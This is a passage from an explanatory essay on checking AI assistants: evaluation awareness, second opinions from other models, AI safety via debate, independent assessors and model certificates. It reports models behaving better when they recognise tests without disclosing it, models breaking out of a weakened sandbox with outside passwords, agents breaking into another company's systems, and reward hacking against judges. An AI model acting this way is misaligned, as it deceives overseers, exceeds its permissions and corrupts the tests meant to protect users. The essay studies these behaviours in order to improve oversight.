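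A model might well behave better if it notices that it is being tested, as a student might on noticing the examiner. This is a weakness of tests of conduct in particular, since a student can't pass a mathematics exam just by realising that it is an exam. AISI points out that tests of conduct have to establish what a model will do when it has the opportunity, which is harder than establishing what it can do.

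Suppose a booking assistant steers 30% of its real customers towards expensive tickets but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, a hundred tests would reveal about 30 cases of steering. If it recognised 96% of them, it could steer in only four, and the expected number of cases would fall to 1.2. The chance of finding none would be 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 30%. The business would need about 250 tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and would then probably dismiss it as a fluke. If the assistant recognised every test, running more wouldn't help. Paired tests don't solve the problem either, because the assistant would behave well towards both customers.

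All the rates in this example are invented. A model can suspect that a conversation is a test without acting differently. It might also suspect a test just as often in real conversations, in which case the tests would still be representative. How well the tests represent real use depends on how much the rate of suspicion differs between the two, and on how much suspicion changes what the model does.

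*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives some evidence on the second question. It reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Tests of those models would therefore have made them look better behaved than they were.

Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examined readings of the model's internals from each audit conversation, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the score reached the threshold in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic did not report the direction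 or size of the change in these choices. The objection is fair, because readers need both to correct the test results.

Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and gave them tasks that mostly could not be solved without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The model may have become better behaved, or better at recognising that it was being tested. Opus 5.5 had a similar rate of 3.3% and scored lower on awareness of being tested, which is mild evidence for real improvement, but only a test that removed this awareness could separate the two explanations.

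Models do not reliably say when they suspect they are being tested, so reading their answers is not enough to tell. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

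Some of the evidence therefore has to come from real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for releasing models in stages and watching how they behave after release, instead of relying mainly on tests beforehand. A travel site could compare what its assistant recommended to richer and poorer customers who made similar requests. Real customers differ in more than their wealth, so it would be harder than in an experiment to tell whether wealth caused a difference in recommendations. Some customers would also have paid too much before anyone noticed the pattern.

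## Second opinions from other AI models

Few users will ever audit an AI assistant, but anyone can ask another assistant the same question in seconds, at little or no cost. People similarly take one dentist's recommendation to a second dentist, and economists have studied how well this protects them.

### Second opinions from people

In the theoretical model in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993), customers can help keep experts honest by visiting several of them. For example, a mechanic who recommends an unnecessary new gearbox may lose the job to another garage. This works best when visits and diagnoses are cheap, while reputation is more likely to keep experts honest when they are expensive.

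A laboratory experiment partly supports this. In *Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016), experts overtreated significantly less when clients could pay for a second opinion. Lowering the price led clients to get more second opinions but did not reduce overtreatment further.

Results from real markets are less encouraging. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% recommended some anyway. A patient who got such a recommendation and picked a second dentist at random would have a 72% chance of being told they needed no treatment, but would still have to decide which dentist to believe. In one version of the experiment, the patient mentioned having uploaded an X-ray to a website that offered free advice. Overtreatment fell only slightly, and the drop could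 have been due to chance.

For *On the value of second opinions* (2021), Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues took computers with broken memory modules to 103 German repair shops. Some customers only asked for a repair, while others added that another shop had already diagnosed a hardware fault. The shops fixed about three-quarters of the computers either way, but charged an average of 228 euros when the customer mentioned the other shop and 189 euros when they didn't. The shops may have expected a customer who had already been to another shop to accept whatever they proposed. When the earlier diagnosis was wrong, repeating it may also have revealed how little the customer knew.

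In theory, cheap checking can leave clients worse off. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a single expert who posts prices and a client who can pay to check the recommendation. If checking is free, the client always learns the truth, and the expert can charge the full value of the treatment. If checking costs a moderate amount, the expert has to cut the price to make checking worthwhile, and the client keeps some of the gain. Kim still expects AI tools to help clients, because checking used to be very expensive.

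In these models, the expert loses a sale when a client goes elsewhere. An AI assistant usually doesn't sell the treatment it recommends, and its developer may never learn that the user checked. A second assistant can therefore reveal bad advice without giving the first one's developer much reason to improve it.

### When two assistants agree

The simplest way to get a second opinion is to ask another assistant the same question in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer. If the user pastes in the first answer, a sycophantic model may just repeat it.

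How much agreement is worth depends on whether the assistants make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether two drugs are safe together. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions (0.1 × 0.1). If the second assistant is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is, both are wrong on 6%. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
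|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Agreement between assistants cuts the user's risk of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2% if their errors are independent, but only to 6.5% if they share errors. Assistants that share errors also disagree less often, which may make them look more reliable.

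The second column is close to what researchers have measured in recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail together. For two models that are each wrong with probability *p*, the correlation is

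(probability that both are wrong − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

In the example with shared errors, this is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56 as well.

Choosing assistants from different companies may not help much. Across all six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The leading models' errors were barely correlated with those of small open models (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so many of their objections would be false alarms.

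*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models also tend to share more of their mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. (The 60% in the example is instead how often the second assistant is wrong when the first is.) Asking many models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

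Some pairs of models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks. The errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while the correlation for the other eight models averaged 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of older versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A pair that works well for one kind of question may therefore work badly for another.

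Assistants can also share a source. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested ways to check answers to financial questions when the source contained false figures. A check that read the same source left 65% of the answers wrong and unflagged, because the passage contained the same false figure. Checking against independent sources reduced this to 23%. Two assistants that find the same web page could fail in the same way.

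Assistants can also share biases, so a second one would probably not have corrected the preference for brand-name drugs that five leading models showed. It could have helped against the drug advertisements in Omar's study, because they swayed some models far more than others. If the assistants recommend different drugs that are both suitable, their disagreement does not show that either is biased.

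When two assistants disagree about something urgent, a patient can follow the more cautious one. That protects against undertreatment but causes some unnecessary trips to hospital.

### Asking for criticism

A user can also show the first assistant's answer to another model and ask what is wrong with it. This makes the second opinion somewhat less independent, but a good criticism names a specific problem that the user may be able to look up, such as a warning in a drug's leaflet.

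It is better to get a second opinion from a model that did not write the answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus in new sessions caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. Song also had to exclude some of the original data because its source was uncertain.

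Criticism helps only if the person or model that receives it can use it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The verdicts improved mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

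Criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Where criticism failed, judges checked the solutions much less after hearing from the critic, and treated its objection as one more opinion. After the first criticism, further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They suggest a problem for patients, who usually meet only the first condition. Patients can easily find a critic that knows more medicine than they do, but they often cannot check its objections.

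### Why honesty might win a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue against each other to help people assess answers they cannot judge alone. Both models see the question and state their answers, then take turns making statements before a human judge decides who has won. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The debates were mainly meant for training. Models would learn from winning and losing, and could afterwards answer users without an opponent.

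The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one model calls a drug safe for a patient with failing kidneys, and the other calls it dangerous. The first replies that the dose is low enough. The second points to the line in the leaflet that rules out the drug for such patients at any dose. The patient doesn't understand the pharmacology but can read that line.

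A debate can make a long argument manageable because the judge has to examine only the part in dispute. For example, if one step in a 1,024-step argument is false, and the honest debater can repeatedly say which half of the remaining steps contains it, the judge has only one step to check after ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

This works only if the honest debater can find the false step. A dishonest debater might build an argument so tangled that its opponent cannot locate the error, even if it can detect that the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge then can't treat a failure to refute a claim as proof that it is true.

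The original theory also assumed that an honest debater had enormous computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest side needs far less, even against an opponent with vastly more. Their proofs concern computations that can be broken into steps, but much everyday advice can't be broken up this way. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of choosing a restaurant, where a compelling lie may defeat the right answer.

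Debaters can also share a blind spot, like any two assistants. If neither knows about a dangerous drug interaction, neither will mention it.

### Judges without the text and judges without the skill

Researchers have tested debate with two kinds of judge. Some could have answered the question if they had seen a text that only the debaters could read. Others lacked the expertise to judge the answers, and there was no hidden text to make up for it. Patients are usually in the second position, because reading the medical literature would not give them a doctor's expertise.

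In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about a story they had not read. The debaters had read it and could quote from it. Debate greatly improved the judges' accuracy, though AI judges still scored lower than one that had read the story (76% against 92.5%).

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single assistant's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. However, a real assistant is right far more often than these consultants, which in most of the experiments had to argue for the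 wrong answer half the time.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used AI judges and extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics and programming. Debate again beat consultancy. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

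*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test of people who lack expertise. Members of the public chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table compares their results, and those of two AI judges, with the earlier results.

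| Judges | What they lacked | Right without debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Khan and colleagues) | The story | 60% | 88% |
| AI models (Khan and colleagues) | The story | 48% | 76% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | Expertise | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | Some of the debaters' ability | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | Some of the debaters' ability | 85% | 79% |

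People without expertise improved after hearing a debate, while those who heard only one side did not (51% before, 49% after). But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. After the debate they were right 58% of the time, which is weak support for a medical decision. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

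Prior beliefs are a problem on contested medical subjects too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges instructed to imitate people with similar backgrounds and beliefs.

Debaters can also exploit the way people judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, faulty logic or repeated appeals to its opening facts. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used them. Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first,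 compared with 41% when it spoke second.

The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. But nobody tailored the tricks to the individual reader, as an assistant with access to a user's past conversations could.

Debate might still help users who never see it, by improving how developers train assistants. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to win approval for wrong answers, much like the models that misled Wen's human raters. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not fall afterwards, compared with a peak of 72.6% without it.

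The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticisms to 150 words, which left it less room to explain a complicated error. They used mathematics so that they could measure the judge's mistakes, but a developer training a model to give financial advice would often have no way to do this.

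### Is judging easier than producing?

Critics and debates are useful only if judging an answer is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, who helped devise the debate method, argues that judging is much easier in most fields. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, and a reader can follow a proof they would never have found. If this also holds for advice, a user can supervise an assistant that knows far more than they do.

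John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, gives a counterexample in the essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020). Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year a farmer protected his family from the disease by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid almost anything for that knowledge, but plenty of people would have offered him cures, and he had no way to tell which to believe. A patient choosing between confident answers from two chatbots has a similar problem, and adding a third chatbot as a critic means deciding whether to trust that one too.

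Christiano's side can reasonably reply that the king did not need to understand cowpox. He could have paid for a trial and counted who caught smallpox, or had rival physicians attack one another's claims. But a trial needs a clear result to count, and credence goods rarely provide one. Rival physicians help if the king can settle their dispute by observing something himself. If he has to judge their theories of disease, he still cannot tell who is right.

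The experiments support each side on different questions. In the logic experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the two AI judges could solve only 13% and 29% of the puzzles themselves, yet a critic clearly improved their verdicts on other models' solutions. This favours Christiano, but the puzzles came with examples that a judge could use to test a solution. The members of the public who judged scientific claims had nothing comparable and did only slightly better than guessing.

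A traveller can reasonably ask a second assistant to find a cheaper flight, because the fare is easy to confirm. A second assistant is much less useful to someone deciding whether to have an operation. That person can ask each assistant which fact would change its recommendation, then ask a doctor about those facts.

An individual user has to guess how often the second model is wrong when the first is, but a business can measure it by giving both models several hundred questions that specialists have already answered. The test has to be fairly large because only the questions the first model gets wrong count towards the estimate. If the first model is wrong 10% of the time, 500 questions yield about 50 errors. If the second model is also wrong on 60% of those, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

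## Outside assessors and certificates for AI models

A second assistant checking an answer sees only the question and that answer, while an employee of the developer can read the training data, query unreleased versions of the model and ask engineers what they rewarded. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders do some of this, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic made a similar promise.

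### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six members. They have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architectural details could leak, because METR may also work for its rivals.

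Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval.

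Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes no payment for its assessments. It is funded by donations, although the companies it assesses give it access and free use of their models. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

A separate project, which began before the six moved in, shows how much a right to redact can matter. The nonprofit METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's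 work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

That is a reasonable argument, but it leaves the public with another expert whose work they can't judge. Still, METR has less reason than Anthropic to reach a comfortable answer.

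### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the organisations can use saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

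| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that one run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
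| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. METR's rule against taking payment applies here as well.

The detailed terms of an assessment can affect what the assessor may publish, as Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same rule applies to redactions, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

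Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Without access to Slack, assessors who see datasets and meet approved colleagues could miss a scheme like the one in the Practice Fusion case, where the contract looked harmless and internal emails revealed the plan. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

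### A low risk and an inadequate report

An earlier METR review shows what an outside assessor can conclude. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of its models as of mid-July. One section argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low".

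Anthropic's argument rested on eight claims. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious damage without anyone noticing. Other claims were that known faults would cause little harm, that the models were very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive fault that nobody had found, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from many of the remaining faults. The argument therefore depended on the models' capabilities, their inclinations and the safeguards around them.

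Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that the six evaluators later got. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

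Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but left out of the public one suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

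These findings are compatible. A doctor may agree that a 20-year-old probably has no heart disease, because few people of that age do, and still think the clinic's test is useless. But the doctor's grounds for reassurance will weaken as the patient ages, and METR's will weaken as models become more capable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier report, separates whether a claim is right from whether the evidence supports it, assessing each major claim partly by whether Anthropic had supplied adequate information to support it.

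A reader who saw only the verdict of "low risk" would have missed the most useful part of the review.

### What a review of loyalty would examine

METR was looking for catastrophic risks, which would not include an assistant overcharging travellers, even across a whole country. Of the autumn's assessments, Transluce's may come closest to the user's problem, because it examines OpenAI's alignment tests. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says these include tests of whether a model misleads users about obstacles that kept it from finishing a task, and whether it follows the Model Spec. A model could be honest about an obstacle such as a missing file and still favour a sponsor's hotel when giving advice.

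Apollo's approach could be adapted to test loyalty. Apollo will test four claims about subversion: that training did not encourage it, that hard testing does not bring it out, that it has not happened in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A developer could make matching claims about favouring its advertisers. To check the first, an assessor would need the reward signals, the training data, and anything the advertising department had contributed to either. To check the second, the assessor would need to run paired tests on the finished product, with sponsorship switched on and off.

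To check the third claim, an assessor would need records of real conversations, to see whether recommendations change when a company starts or stops paying. METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data. That gap may be tolerable in an inquiry into catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, but it would severely limit an inquiry into how an assistant treats its customers. The assessor could perhaps work with anonymised records or send the company queries to run on its own data. To check the fourth claim, the assessor could secretly plant a small bias in a test copy and see whether the company's monitoring caught it.

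In such a review, the assessor could not rely on METR's main reason for reassurance, because a model needs no unusual ability to recommend a more expensive flight. The models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested already did so. The assessor would have to rely on evidence about training and safeguards, the area where METR found Anthropic's report weakest.

In another respect, loyalty is easier to assess than the risk of catastrophe. Catastrophes are rare and assessors cannot wait for them to happen, but an assistant with millions of users makes enough recommendations for even a small bias to show up in the totals. The design of the test would still matter. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned that safety test results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. An assessor of loyalty should therefore publish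 the scenarios, or at least their design, and let someone else repeat the test.

### When the assessed party picks the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors. Economists have tested how much this matters in an industry where somebody can check the answers.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement at a randomly selected 233 of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent technicians remeasured a random sample of their readings. In the second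 year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

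AI assessment uses very little of this package. No one assigns assessors to developers, at random or otherwise. In the Practice Fusion settlement, by contrast, prosecutors picked the overseer from the company's candidates. There is no central fund either. METR relies on donations instead of fees from developers, but it still needs an invitation, and a developer that disliked its last report could invite someone else. So far METR has been willing to criticise its hosts in public, which is some evidence that it can withstand this pressure.

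Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test its models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and earns money by helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it does not seem disinterested.

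The remeasurements have no real counterpart either. OpenAI has four assessors, but each is working on a different question, so they will not catch one another's mistakes. Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder still. In Gujarat, a second technician could check a reading by putting a probe into the same chimney. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and no standard claims for an auditor to verify. Loyalty to users is easier to remeasure, because two assessors can run the same paired test on the same assistant and compare their counts.

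### Proposals for standing certificates

The autumn's arrangements are voluntary, and the companies wrote most of the rules. Several proposals would make outside assessment more regular.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, auditors need more access and take less on trust, and the fourth requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. They recommend the first level as a baseline for leading developers and the second as an early goal for the most advanced. OpenAI's short, narrow pilots seem close to the first level, while METR's team at Anthropic may be moving towards the second.

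The levels would let users tell a deep inspection from a superficial one, which most certificates do not. But they measure how thoroughly an auditor checked, so a user would also need to know what the auditor was checking, since a fourth-level audit of protection against bioweapons would not cover hotel recommendations.

In the United States, some state bills would give private verifiers an official role. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general designate organisations to certify AI models. A developer could then use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. LawAI objects to letting developers hire their own verifiers for this reason. A state could borrow from Gujarat by designating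 several verifiers and assigning them to developers at random.

California's more modest SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. Congress could override state schemes. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have pre-empted much of state law.

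The EU's AI Act does not require a certificate for a general-purpose model either. It puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and guard against theft. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later. A voluntary code of practice adds independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code singles out four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to disloyal advice, but the code addresses large-scale harm, so it would not cover an assistant that steers a user to a slightly more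 expensive flight.

### From the certificate to the user

Suppose an independent assessor certified that a model recommends the same flights to rich and poor travellers. The certificate would apply only to one version of the model under the conditions of the test. A traveller uses the model through a booking site, with a system prompt, a product list and search results that the assessor may never have seen.

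The model may also have changed since it was assessed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, posed a low catastrophic risk but may already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. In the meantime METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A useful certificate would therefore name the exact version and prompt, and lapse when either changed.

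Even then, the traveller would have to know that the certified model was the one answering. The provider might have substituted a cheaper model, or compressed the certified one to save money, which could slightly alter its answers.

One way to check is to compare answers statistically. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt produces a characteristic range of answers. The tester collects answers from a trusted copy and from the service, then calculates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to 31 services that rented out access to Meta's open Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, so some of those providers may only have compressed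 the model or configured it differently.

A provider that uses a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch than one that always uses it. Suppose the advertised model gets 90% of a set of questions right and the cheaper one 80%. If the provider always used the cheaper model, a tester would need about 200 answers each from the provider and the trusted copy for a four-in-five chance of detecting the swap. If the provider used it for a random tenth of requests, accuracy would fall only to 89%, and the tester would need nearly 15,000 answers from each. Comparing whole answers is more sensitive than counting correct ones, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based on text alone had difficulty detecting both mixing and compression.

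Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. A business can instead save a large sample of answers on the day of the audit and compare later answers with it. This would reveal many changes, including harmless ones, and the business would at least know when to repeat the audit.

Hardware attestation uses the chip, rather than the model's answers, to check that a service is running the certified model. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer. Before the service starts, software on the protected processor computes a fingerprint of the program and the model's weights. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the files. The chip signs it with this key, and the user's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one on the certificate. If the fingerprint also covers the system prompt, the same check could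 confirm that a published prompt is the one in use.

The user then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the data centre. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses cheap equipment on a server's memory to extract the keys that sign such statements. The attack requires access to the server, which the provider suspected of cheating usually has.

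A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it computes a proof that those weights produce that answer to the user's question. Anyone can verify the proof quickly, and faking one is practically impossible. Making the proof is slow, however. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small compared with leading assistants' models. A provider could instead prove only a random sample of answers later, provided it had committed to every answer before the sample was drawn and could not choose which ones to prove.

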